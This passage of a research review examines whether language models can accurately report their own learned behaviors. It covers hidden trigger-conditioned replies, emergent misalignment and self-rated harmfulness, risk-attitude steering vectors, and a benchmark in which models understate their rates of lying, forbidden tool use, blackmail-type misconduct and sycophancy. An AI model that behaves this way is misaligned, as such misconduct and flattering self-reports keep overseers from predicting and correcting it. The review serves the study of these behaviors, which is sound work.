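Reports can lag behind behavior even when a model is trained directly on them. Blandfort and Pawar note that one round of such training teaches a model about its earlier behavior, which the training itself may have changed. The trained model can therefore accurately report how it used to behave rather than how it behaves now.

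### A hidden habit of replying in French

Some learned behaviors are much easier to report than the preferences of 100 characters. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to take risks and another to write insecure code, each with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, on a single layer. When asked, the risk-taking model described its tendency correctly 100 percent of the time, and the insecure-code model did so 85 percent of the time. Each model had only one tendency to describe, and a correct answer had to state only its direction.

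Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested how reports of a single behavior change during training. They fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 500 requests. The 150 that contained a rare marker had French replies, and the other 350 had ordinary English replies. The model gradually learned to answer in French only when it saw the marker.

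The researchers saved the model at five points during training and measured how much more French each saved version used with the marker than without it. A score of 0 means the marker made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model always replied in French with the marker and never without it.

To get the reports, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a second adapter separately for each saved version of the model. They first compared the model's internal activations on its training requests with those on ordinary requests. They then trained the adapter to keep this difference active while the model answered general questions about itself, none of which mentioned French or hidden triggers. The experiment therefore measures what the model can report with the adapter, which is more than it would report unaided. Without the adapter, a fully trained model of the same kind correctly described its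 behavior on only 27 percent of prompts.

At the first two checkpoints, the behavior scores were 0.00 and 0.26, and the model correctly described its behavior on at most 8 percent of prompts. From the third checkpoint onward, the behavior score was at least 0.70, and the model's descriptions were correct on more than 50 percent of prompts. That percentage fell slightly at the last checkpoint, where the behavior score was 0.96, but the drop was small enough to be random variation.

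In this experiment, accurate reports appeared at about the same time as the behavior, without the long delay seen in the Qwen3 preference experiment. This is good evidence that the reports depended on what the model had learned. The researchers used the same training requests to build the adapter at every point, so reports that only repeated information from those requests should have been accurate from the start.

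The jump is partly a result of the scoring. Kutsyk and Zieliński sampled five answers to each of 100 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any of its answers described the behavior. If every answer were equally likely to be correct, an 8 percent success rate would mean that about 1.6 percent of individual answers were correct, and a 50 percent rate would mean about 13 percent. They also have no measurements between behavior scores of 0.26 and 0.70, so the results also fit a steep but continuous rise.

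A reader could learn from these reports that the behavior exists, but not how often to expect it. The success rate measures how readily the model mentions its behavior, and in a correct answer the model says only that it sometimes replies in French. That answer would be correct whether the model follows the marker occasionally or always. Models also often named the right behavior but invented the condition for it, such as a user greeting them in Spanish.

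### Self-ratings of harmfulness

Ratings on a scale could in principle convey more than whether a behavior is present. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked models to rate their own harmfulness before and after it changed. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in many unrelated situations.

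The team fine-tuned two copies of each of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and the other on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then realigned each copy by training it further on correct answers or secure code. With the three original models, this gave 15 models to compare.

The researchers measured harmfulness by giving each model 320 provocative prompts, generating ten answers to each and keeping the most harmful one. GPT-4.1 scored these answers, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The models rated themselves in four formats: choosing between words such as "harmless" and "harmful", giving a number from 0 to 10, rating their agreement with a statement, and answering in one of two languages that stood for the two words. The researchers averaged the four results into a single score from 0 to 1.

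The original models had harmfulness scores of 0.07 or 0.08 and self-ratings of 0.06 or less on the harmless–harmful scale. The other 12 models varied much more.

| Training data and model | Harmfulness when misaligned | Self-rating when misaligned | Harmfulness after realignment | Self-rating after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Trivia, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
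| Trivia, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Code, GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Code, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Code, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Across all 15 models, Vaugrante and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.79 between harmfulness and self-rating. The self-ratings clearly change when an ordinary model becomes misaligned, but they are a less reliable measure of the size of that change. The rank correlation calculated from the table is 0.78 among the six misaligned models and only 0.41 among the six realigned ones. With so few models, both figures are very uncertain.

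Self-ratings can be misleading after realignment. The self-rating of the nano model trained on trivia fell from 0.63 to 0.17, which suggested that it had mostly recovered, but its harmfulness fell only from 0.73 to 0.60. The mini model trained on code rated itself slightly more harmful after realignment, although it had become considerably less harmful. The two scales don't share a unit, so their values can't be compared directly. But a self-rating that tracked strength well should at least have moved in the same direction as behavior, and by a larger amount when behavior changed more.

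These self-ratings are more graded than the reports about French, since they take many values between 0 and 1. Some of this gradation may come from averaging, because two of the four formats allow only two clear answers. In those formats, a model that chose "harmful" in 60 percent of trials would score 0.6 without ever rating its harmfulness as moderate. The self-ratings also depend on the format. Models trained on trivia seemed very harmful when they chose between two words, but gave their lowest self-ratings when asked for a number.

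The link between self-ratings and behavior also depends on the training data. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on six kinds of harmful examples. They then asked each resulting model which of two descriptions it resembled more, one of a well-behaved AI system or one of a harmful one.

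Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the harmful description in at least 96 percent of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved one. Yet when given ten attempts at each test question, these three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65, 97 and 92 percent of the questions, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, showed a similar but less complete split.

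Training on harmful examples may make a model adopt the character of a malicious assistant, which would both give harmful advice and describe itself as harmful. The model's report could then match its behavior without the model examining that behavior. In the three models that chose the well-behaved description, training may have changed how they act but not how they describe themselves.

Even these three models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from aligned to misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The ratings therefore reflected some of the change that did not show up when the models chose between two descriptions. But the ratings did not reflect the size of the change. The insecure-code model gave harmful answers to far fewer questions than the other two, and all three ratings were below the middle of the scale.

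## Reported and actual willingness to take risks

A model trained on the preferences of 100 characters has 500 weights to report, whereas an attitude to risk is a single tendency that a few hundred training choices can push to an extreme. Risk attitude is therefore a convenient test of whether a model can describe what it has learned, but a weak test of whether it can report how strong the tendency is.

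### Always risky or always safe

Betley and colleagues introduced the experiment in 2025, and other teams have since repeated it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Researchers train one copy of a model on answers that always pick the riskier of two options, and another copy on answers that always pick the safer one. The training questions don't label the options as risky or safe. The researchers then ask each copy about its attitude to risk, a question that never came up in training, and the copies can describe themselves correctly.

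*Interim Research Report*, a precursor to Wang and colleagues' paper, gives an example from the 288 questions. The model has to post one of two memes. The safe meme will get 100 likes, while the risky one will get either 1,000 likes or none.

Bozoukov and colleagues asked their risk-taking model whether it preferred risk or safety and how fine-tuning had changed its choices between lotteries. They also asked it to rate itself from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

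Models' ratings of their own willingness to take risks can't measure its strength when the models come from only two extreme groups. If the risky models all rated themselves 60 and the safe ones 40, the correlation between training and rating would be perfect. It would also be perfect with ratings of 95 and 5, or of 100 and 99. Even ideal reports from these models would be either 100 or 0, which show only the direction of the preference. Plunkett and colleagues' attribute weights, by contrast, could fall anywhere between two extremes.

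The correct rating may be unclear. The meme question doesn't give the odds, but if they are even, the risky meme gets 500 likes on average, five times as many as the safe one. Someone who cares only about the average would choose it every time. A model trained on many questions like this could therefore have learned either to ignore risk or to seek it out. A rating of 50 would be accurate for a model that ignores risk and much too low for one that seeks it. To find out which the model learned, researchers would have to offer it gambles that have a worse average outcome than the safe option.

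### Models with a moderate attitude to risk

Testing how precisely models report their willingness to take risks requires models trained to several levels between the extremes, and a way to measure those levels. One common measure is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser finds as attractive as a gamble. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) and a sure amount ranging from 5 to 15 tokens. A model that ignores risk is indifferent between the two when the sure amount is 10 tokens. One that switches to the sure amount at 7 is risk-averse, and one that keeps gambling until the sure amount reaches 13 is risk-seeking.

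Researchers could train models to switch at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 tokens, then ask each one where it switches. The reports and the behavior would both be measured in tokens, so this would test absolute level as well as relative strength. The share of risky choices alone would be a poorer target, because a model that gambles at random half the time can have the same share as one that gambles only when the terms are good.

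Fine-tuning can produce moderate attitudes. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a utility for investments equal to the expected return minus β times the average squared return. A larger β means more aversion to risk. For each pair of investments, the training specified how strongly the model should favor one over the other, as well as which it should pick. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports these results:

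| Target β | β recovered from choices | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The misses are small, but at about four standard errors they are probably not just noise. If returns are in percentage points, the two models would differ on realistic choices, such as between an investment that returns 8 percent with a standard deviation of 5 and one that returns 9 percent with a standard deviation of 20. The nearly neutral model would favor the 9 percent return, and the more averse model would favor the 8 percent return. These measurements come from choices, so they don't show whether either model could report its level of risk aversion.

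The tests for *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) include gambles that a mildly cautious agent should accept and a very cautious one should refuse. The utility of an amount x is 1 − e^(−ax), with a equal to 0.01 for mild caution and 0.10 for strong caution. A coin flip that wins 100 or loses 40 has an expected utility of about 0.07 when a is 0.01, and about −26 when a is 0.10. Refusing has a utility of 0, so only the mildly cautious agent should accept. Both agents could truthfully call themselves cautious, but a person who relied on that description would predict the same choice for both and be wrong about one of them.

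Questionnaires designed for people could provide graded self-reports. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes one with 13 questions, each scored from 1 (risk-averse) to 4 (risk-seeking). The paper also includes instructions for a model to act as a cautious investor planning for retirement or as an aggressive young trader. A model can follow such an instruction without being able to report its own attitude to risk. A better test would give the questionnaire, with no instruction about risk, to models fine-tuned to several levels of risk tolerance. The most informative result would be whether the scores correctly rank the models with intermediate levels, because a model that could report only whether it was risk-averse or risk-seeking could still score near the correct end of the scale.

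Such tests also need stable behavior. Mikaelson and colleagues changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed, but Claude Opus 5's shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate conversations, so no single reported number could be accurate to within half a token in both settings. Most of the newest models were also close to risk-neutral, which leaves little natural variation for them to report and makes deliberate training more useful.

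### One vector changes both choices and self-descriptions

Wang and colleagues studied what risk training changes inside Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They found that a LoRA adapter on one layer worked as well as adapters on every layer, if that layer was roughly between the 20th and 30th. With the single adapter, the model made the choices it had learned and correctly described its own attitude to risk.

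An adapter can add a different vector to the model's activations for each input. To see whether this one did, the team ran it on a training question about risk and a description of the Battle of Trafalgar, and recorded the vectors it added at the last 20 positions of each. The 40 vectors lay almost exactly along a single line, so the adapter was adding nearly the same thing to both texts.

If so, the adapter should be unnecessary. The team kept all of the original model's parameters fixed and trained a single vector to add to its activations just before it answered. The training examples again contained only choices. This vector produced the learned choices and the matching self-descriptions at least as well as the adapter did.

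Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents risk and caution and uses this representation in many tasks. Training on choices finds a vector that activates the representation, which also affects the model's answers to questions about itself. There may be more than one such vector. In the precursor, the trained vector for caution and the one taken from the adapter pointed about 60 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.5).

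Researchers can get some direct evidence of what a vector represents by comparing it with the directions that make a model more likely to produce particular words. The vector from the cautious model's adapter was closest to the directions for words such as "cautious" and "reduce", in several languages, and farthest from those for words such as "thrilling".

This also suggests that the self-descriptions may not require self-awareness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a thought experiment in which researchers stimulate neurons that push a model toward the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The model may answer "love" only because the word has become more likely. The paper does not count this as awareness, since the model never registers its own state before answering. Similarly, a push toward caution could make a model both choose the safe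 option and call itself cautious, without the description being based on the choices.

The precursor tested this idea by removing the word "you" from the self-description questions. The fine-tuned models answered the impersonal versions in much the same way, so their answers did not depend on the question being about themselves. A commenter on *Interim Research Report* objected that asking whether risk or safety is better is hardly different from asking which the model prefers. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the models examine themselves, because both kinds of question seem to measure a general lean toward risk or toward safety.

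A model's descriptions of itself could help predict its behavior even if the model does not examine itself, because one internal quantity might drive both its choices and its descriptions. Their usefulness depends on whether the descriptions and the model's behavior remain correlated under other conditions and in other behaviors.

### Extension to other behaviors

Bozoukov and colleagues tried the same approach on insecure code and on a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get another player to say a secret word without saying it first. For each behavior, they compared a one-layer adapter with a vector extracted from it and with a vector trained from scratch.

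| Behavior | Adapter | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 56% | 53% | 61% |

The figures are the share of answers in which the model showed knowledge of its learned behavior. A single vector reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on self-description, even for the game, where the model had to identify a particular word.

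Each behavior seems to need its own vector. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and when a vector for one behavior was added, the model described the other correctly only 10 to 22 percent of the time. When Bozoukov and colleagues removed everything that the risk vectors shared with the code vectors, the model still described its risk-taking correctly in at least 92 percent of answers. So a model's success at reporting its attitude to risk is poor evidence that it can report anything else.

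The account explains conditional behaviors less well. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A single vector taught the model this rule almost perfectly, which is surprising because they added the same vector whether or not the trigger was there. But neither the vector nor an adapter enabled the model to report the trigger, and with either one it did worse than the original model on questions about the trigger. The usual push toward risk or safety did not help the model describe the condition it had learned.

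Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that there is no general reason why the direction that produces a behavior should influence what a model reports about itself. Companies train assistants heavily to describe themselves as helpful and harmless, and these stock answers may override any such influence. In the one case they tested, adding their vectors at runtime did not reproduce the accurate reports they had obtained by training an adapter. The single-vector account may work well for risk partly because assistants have no strong stock answer about gambling.

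### Vectors that change only one of the two

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, ran a much broader test and got a very different result. They steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3) by adding a fixed vector to each model's activations while it ran. They added the same vector when the model made choices and when it answered questions about itself, so a difference between its choices and its answers could not come from different instructions in the prompts.

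The team measured behavior with two tasks that psychologists use with people. In the Columbia Card Task, a player turns over cards for points and risks hitting a loss card. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a player earns more with each pump of a balloon but may burst it. The self-reports came from two questionnaires. In DOSPERT, respondents rate how willing they are to do various risky things. The BFI-44 is a general personality test, which the team scored for traits associated with risk-taking.

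They built vectors in nine ways. Two started from instructions for the task, such as "flip as many cards as possible". Another two used the model's own choices in the task, with no written description. The other five started from descriptions of people, either as risk-takers or as having general traits such as being outgoing and imaginative.

The team counted a vector as having worked if its effect was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors added in the same way.

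| Source of the vector | Cases where behavior changed | Cases where self-report changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions for the task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

A vector built from a description of a thrill-seeker usually made a model describe itself as more of a risk-taker, but it never reliably made the model take more risks. Vectors built from choices changed behavior by a median of 42 standard deviations but self-report by only 1.8, which is within the range of changes that random vectors produced.

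A standard deviation here measures how much random vectors change a particular outcome, so 42 on a card game and 1.8 on a questionnaire are in different units. An effect that missed the cutoff was also not necessarily zero. But the pattern held when Kocielnik and colleagues used the raw changes in the models' answer probabilities, and the differences are too large to depend on exactly where the cutoff lies.

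The vectors built from instructions were an apparent exception, since they often changed both outcomes. The team suspected that these vectors worked through superficial cues, because an instruction to flip many cards is also an instruction to give a large number. The team removed twelve such cues from the vectors, including ones for quantity and response format. Afterward, the instruction vectors had no reliable effect on behavior at any strength. They kept only 32 percent of their effect, compared with 74 percent for the vectors built from choices.

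An earlier experiment found a similar difference between words and choices. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built one vector for Gemma 2 9B from lists of words about risk and safety, and another from the model's own choices in 3,000 pairs of gambles. The word-based vector had little effect on later gambles, whereas the choice-based one clearly raised or lowered the model's willingness to take them. This supports the finding that a vector can correspond to words about risk without controlling risky choices.

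Personality vectors can still change the tone of a model's ordinary conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built vectors for impulsiveness and three other states by instructing models to adopt them. A second model compared the resulting replies without knowing how they were made, and could usually tell which was more impulsive, for example. But turning over another card when points are at stake is a different kind of behavior, and a model can sound bold without doing it.

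Kocielnik and colleagues also found that reported and actual risk-taking could move in opposite directions in all four models. A change in how a model describes itself therefore does not reliably indicate a change in its behavior.

### Do reports rise with behavior?

The single-vector account suggests that a model's reports could reflect the strength of a preference through the vector's length. Milder training might produce a shorter vector, which would make both the model's choices and its self-ratings more moderate. Researchers have varied the length of risk vectors, but they have not shown that a model's reported willingness to take risks changes to the same degree as its actual willingness.

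In the precursor to Wang and colleagues' paper, researchers added the risk vector at 12 strengths in each direction, from 0.001 to 2.048 times its original length, and recorded answers to both choice questions and self-description questions. But for each layer they reported only the largest effect among strengths below a cutoff. The results indicate that similar layers matter for both kinds of question, but they don't show how the answers changed as the vector grew.

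One commenter noticed that the vector had a smaller effect on the self-descriptions than on the choices, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning changes awareness less than behavior. The researcher replied that the two sets of questions were too different for their effect sizes to be compared. Without a common unit, a smaller change in self-description could mean that the model understates its tendency, or only that answers to those questions are harder to shift.

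Zhu and colleagues also scaled their vectors over a wide range and measured the model's choices between gambles. They asked the model to rate the riskiness of events such as cheating on an exam. These ratings are judgments about the world, so they can't show whether the model would report a change in its own willingness to take risks.

Martorell and Bianchi did measure self-ratings. Across eight models, steering from one end of a state to the other moved the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 9, depending on the state. But a rating followed its own state more closely than it followed any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. So a model that rated itself as more impulsive might instead have become less focused or more cheerful.

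Kocielnik and colleagues measured choices and self-reports at vector strengths from 0.5 to 8, where 1 was the standard setting. With vectors built from instructions, both rose as the strength increased. This result comes closest to showing reported and actual risk rising together, but most of the behavioral effect came from the superficial cues. With vectors built from choices, behavior changed more at higher strengths, but self-reports remained unreliable. With vectors built from descriptions of people, no strength reliably changed behavior.

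Even if a model's self-ratings rose with its risk-taking, they might not show how often it takes risks. Suppose that increasing a vector's strength from 0 to 1 to 2 raises the share of risky choices from 50 to 88 to 98 percent, while the model's self-rating rises from 50 to 62 to 73. A user who took the rating of 73 to mean that the model gambles about three quarters of the time would greatly underestimate the actual rate of 98 percent, even though the ratings rise in the right order. To estimate behavior from ratings, researchers would have to work out how the two correspond, then check that the correspondence holds for other models and tasks.

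### Does training create the link?

Wang and colleagues and Kocielnik and colleagues both derived vectors from choices, but of these vectors, only Wang and colleagues' reliably changed self-descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a connection between behavior and self-report that is weak in the original model. If so, steering the original model would affect one without the other, whereas training on risky choices would affect both.

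This explanation fits the successes of fine-tuned models, but Wang and colleagues got the same result from a single vector without changing any of Gemma's parameters. The model must already have had a connection that carried the vector's effect to its self-descriptions. Training therefore only had to find a vector that used this connection, rather than build a new one. Perhaps none of Kocielnik and colleagues' nine methods found such a vector.

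Training may find a better vector because the 288 training questions put a risky and a safe option into a variety of situations, and a vector that works in all of them has to capture something general. Kocielnik and colleagues built each choice-based vector from one task, and it kept only 7 percent of its effect on the other task. They also built it by comparing situations in which the model turned over more cards with those in which it turned over fewer, and some of those situations may have offered better terms. The vector could then represent a good moment to continue rather than a liking for risk, and there would be no reason for it to affect answers to a questionnaire.

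Although the vector from a single card game did not transfer between tasks, models could still have a general attitude to risk that the vector fails to capture. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that the ranking of models by their willingness to take risks was stable across three tasks.

The difference may also come from the questions. A vector that makes words about caution more likely should easily change a model's choice between the words "risk" and "safety". DOSPERT instead asks about specific activities, and the BFI-44 doesn't mention risk at all. Wang and colleagues' vector might do no better on these questionnaires than the choice-based vectors did. If so, the overlap between the vector and the wording of the simplest questions would explain the difference, without any special link created by training.

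The strength of the intervention is a less likely explanation. Training a model to always take the risky option is an extreme intervention, so even a weak link between its preferences and its self-descriptions might be visible. But Kocielnik and colleagues increased their choice-based vectors to eight times the standard strength and did not get reliable changes in self-report. The models also differed, since Gemma 3 12B was not among the four they tested.

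One experiment could distinguish between most of these possibilities. Researchers could train vectors on varied risky choices in Kocielnik and colleagues' four models, at several levels of risk tolerance, then measure how the vectors change behavior in the card game and the balloon task and answers to both questionnaires. If self-reports and behavior rose together across those levels, training on varied choices would be enough to link them, and the size of the reports would contain usable information. If only the answers to simple questions about risk and safety changed, the correct self-descriptions in the original design would reflect word associations more than knowledge of how the model behaves.

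## Models without special fine-tuning: predicted rates, questionnaires and stated reasons

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the tendency they asked about. Ordinary models also have preferences and habits that researchers didn't deliberately create, and someone who wants to know how a model will act usually has to ask about those. Accurate answers about them are harder to interpret. A model that predicts it will rarely lie may be right only because AI assistants in general rarely lie, and it could have made the same prediction about any of them.

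Blandfort and Pawar ran a broad test of whether models' predictions about themselves contain more than this general knowledge. They measured how often models acted in certain ways and asked the models to predict those rates. They also asked the same questions about AI agents in general.

### Predicting rates of behavior

The benchmark combines nine evaluations. Four measure accuracy on exam questions, giving in to a user who disagrees, picking an answer the model believes is wrong in order to earn more points, and discrimination between demographic groups. The other five measure lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool under pressure, breaking an airline's booking policy, handing a customer over to a human, and misconduct such as blackmail when something threatens the model's goals. Six of the twelve entries are small and mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and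 DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation measures how often the model shows a behavior in each of 7 to 33 test conditions, such as exam subjects. For a direct self-report, the model reads a description of a condition and estimates in how many of 100 such situations it would show the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predicted and measured rates across conditions, separately for each model and evaluation, and then averaged the correlations. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

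This is a stricter test of strength than a correlation over attribute weights, because the rates run from 0 to 100 percent and have no sign to predict, except for the discrimination scores, which are differences between groups. A model gets no credit for predicting only that it sometimes gives in to users.

### A worked case: giving in to pushback

The evaluation of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) uses 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The model answers a question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model abandons.

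Suppose a model gets 15 of the 20 law questions right and abandons six of those answers. Its rate is 40 percent, with a standard error of about 13 points because there are so few answers. If the true rates vary across subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 15² / (15² + 13²), or 0.57. The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability, about 0.76.

Self-report did poorly for Llama 3.3 70B. The model predicted that it would give in 0 percent of the time in every subject, so its predictions could not correlate with its measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar then showed it the exact questions and the user's objections and had it predict its response to each. Averaged by subject, these predictions correlated with its measured rates at +0.20. The average rate at which other models gave in, which uses no self-report from Llama, correlated with Llama's measured rates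 at +0.37.

Blandfort and Pawar also estimate how much of a model's behavior is specific to that model. They divide the correlation with other models' behavior by the noise ceiling, square the result and subtract it from 1. With the illustrative ceiling above, the share for Llama would be 1 − (0.37/0.76)², or 0.76, so about three quarters of the reliable variation in its rates would be specific to it. That would leave plenty for a model with self-knowledge to report, though the estimate is an upper limit because a model may have habits it cannot report.

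Across the evaluations, the model-specific share ranges from about 0.04 for exam accuracy to about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. Different models do poorly on the same exam subjects, so a model could predict its own accuracy well from general knowledge. General knowledge is much less useful for predicting when a model will break airline policy, because models do so in very different situations.

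### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI systems

The average correlations over the whole benchmark were:

| What the model sees | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Information clearly improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, the two questions worked about equally well, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be noise.

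Models also showed no special self-knowledge when given their own measured rates from other conditions. Their predictions for new conditions scored +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, scored +0.28.

The figure of +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of the random error in each, so it doesn't mean that a typical other model predicts the target better than the target does. A fairer comparison tests one model's answers against its own behavior and against other models' behavior. With the exact items, the answers fitted the model's own behavior (+0.27) barely better than other models' behavior (+0.25), which is the strongest evidence in the benchmark that the predictions are mostly generic.

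After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how the other models behaved, the predictions made from exact items still had a slight correlation (+0.12) with the model's own behavior, mainly because of the discrimination and sycophancy evaluations. This remaining correlation could partly reflect self-knowledge. It could also come from understanding the test items well, in ways that the other models' average behavior doesn't capture.

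Measurement noise doesn't explain the weak results, because with exact items the median score was only 27 percent of its noise ceiling. The models' predictions were consistent when the researchers repeated the questions, so the models weren't guessing at random. The larger models' direct self-reports were better than the smaller models' by only 0.02, and the margin of error allows for either a modest improvement or a modest decline.

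Models did better when asked for a relative judgment than when asked for a number. They read descriptions of two situations and picked the one in which they were more likely to act in the given way. These choices scored +0.22, compared with +0.04 for direct self-report. Ranking situations may be easier for models than estimating rates. The format also doesn't require a model to say outright that it has a bad habit, and it helped on the forbidden-tool evaluation, where models had denied the behavior when asked directly.

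### Understated rates of harmful behavior

The table gives the signed bias (predicted rate minus measured rate) in percentage points, for predictions from a description.

| Behavior | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Misconduct when goals are under threat | −33 | −17 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 |
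| Giving in to pushback | −8 | +5 |
| Picking a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |
| Exam accuracy | −8 | −15 |

Across the six harmful behaviors, models gave rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. For exam accuracy, where a high rate looks good, they gave rates 7 points higher for themselves. So the word "you" shifts the rate in whichever direction is more flattering.

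Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general, which reduces this bias on average but doesn't make the typical prediction more accurate. Predictions about AI agents missed the model's measured rate by an average of 27 points, compared with 25 for its predictions about itself. The general question produces both large overestimates and large underestimates, which partly cancel when averaged. On picking wrong answers for points, models were almost exactly right about their own average rate but far too pessimistic about AI agents.

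The understatement seems to come partly from models stating a policy instead of estimating a frequency. When asked what it would do, a model tends to answer that it would not give in, for example, which amounts to a prediction of exactly 0 percent. When asked about a typical AI system, the same model estimates a frequency. In a follow-up test on six models, 72 percent of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of answers to the same question about a typical AI system.

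Models can deny a behavior more strongly when it is described more explicitly. Given a short description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would pick the high-scoring wrong answer 75 percent of the time. When told explicitly that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, it predicted 0 percent. Casual wording had the opposite effect on Llama 4 Maverick. When the prompt included slang and a remark that models do this all the time, it gave useful predictions about forbidden tools, with a correlation of about 0.47. The same wording failed with the other models.

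Every model denied that it would use a forbidden tool, and some of these denials were accurate. GPT-5.5 never used one in the test conditions, and neither did Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on. The benchmark excludes these cases because a model that always behaves the same way has no variation to predict, so the average errors above leave out some accurate answers. But other models did use forbidden tools, so a user could not have told from the denials which models to trust.

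### Questionnaires compared with behavior

Personality questionnaires cover general tendencies rather than rates in specific situations. They usually come from research on people, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its behavior might only mean that human traits describe models badly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to remove this problem by writing 300 items about known habits of models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers.

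Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five consistent traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of them on the same traits.

Models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. The ratings were reliable enough to allow a much higher correlation, with noise ceilings from 0.55 to 0.78 and an average correlation of 0.51 with separate ratings by AI judges. Human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, but models' self-reports of it correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

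Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40. This may be real, since wordiness is easy to observe and not very shameful, but the margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and one fairly high score among five traits could be luck. Models' ratings of their own verbosity also correlated only weakly (0.12) with the word count of their replies.

The self-reports also varied with the question format. Some items measured agreement with a statement, and others offered four responses to a scenario. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated even when both targeted the same tendency, so no single measure of behavior could match both.

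In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) compared models' self-reported altruism with their behavior. Each of 24 models rated itself on 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 7, then made 17 choices between a selfish and an altruistic option, three times each. The average self-rating corresponded to 77.5 percent of the scale, while the models picked the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time. Andric calls this difference of about 12 percentage points overconfidence.

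That conclusion treats two different scales as if they had the same unit. The average self-rating was 5.65 out of 7, and (5.65 − 1)/6 gives 77.5 percent. But a model that agrees fairly strongly with statements about helping others has not predicted that it will choose altruistically in 77.5 percent of these scenarios. Harder scenarios would have widened the gap and easier ones would have closed it, without any change in the models' self-knowledge. The choices also differed from the self-ratings because they asked the models to advise a friend, not to decide for themselves.

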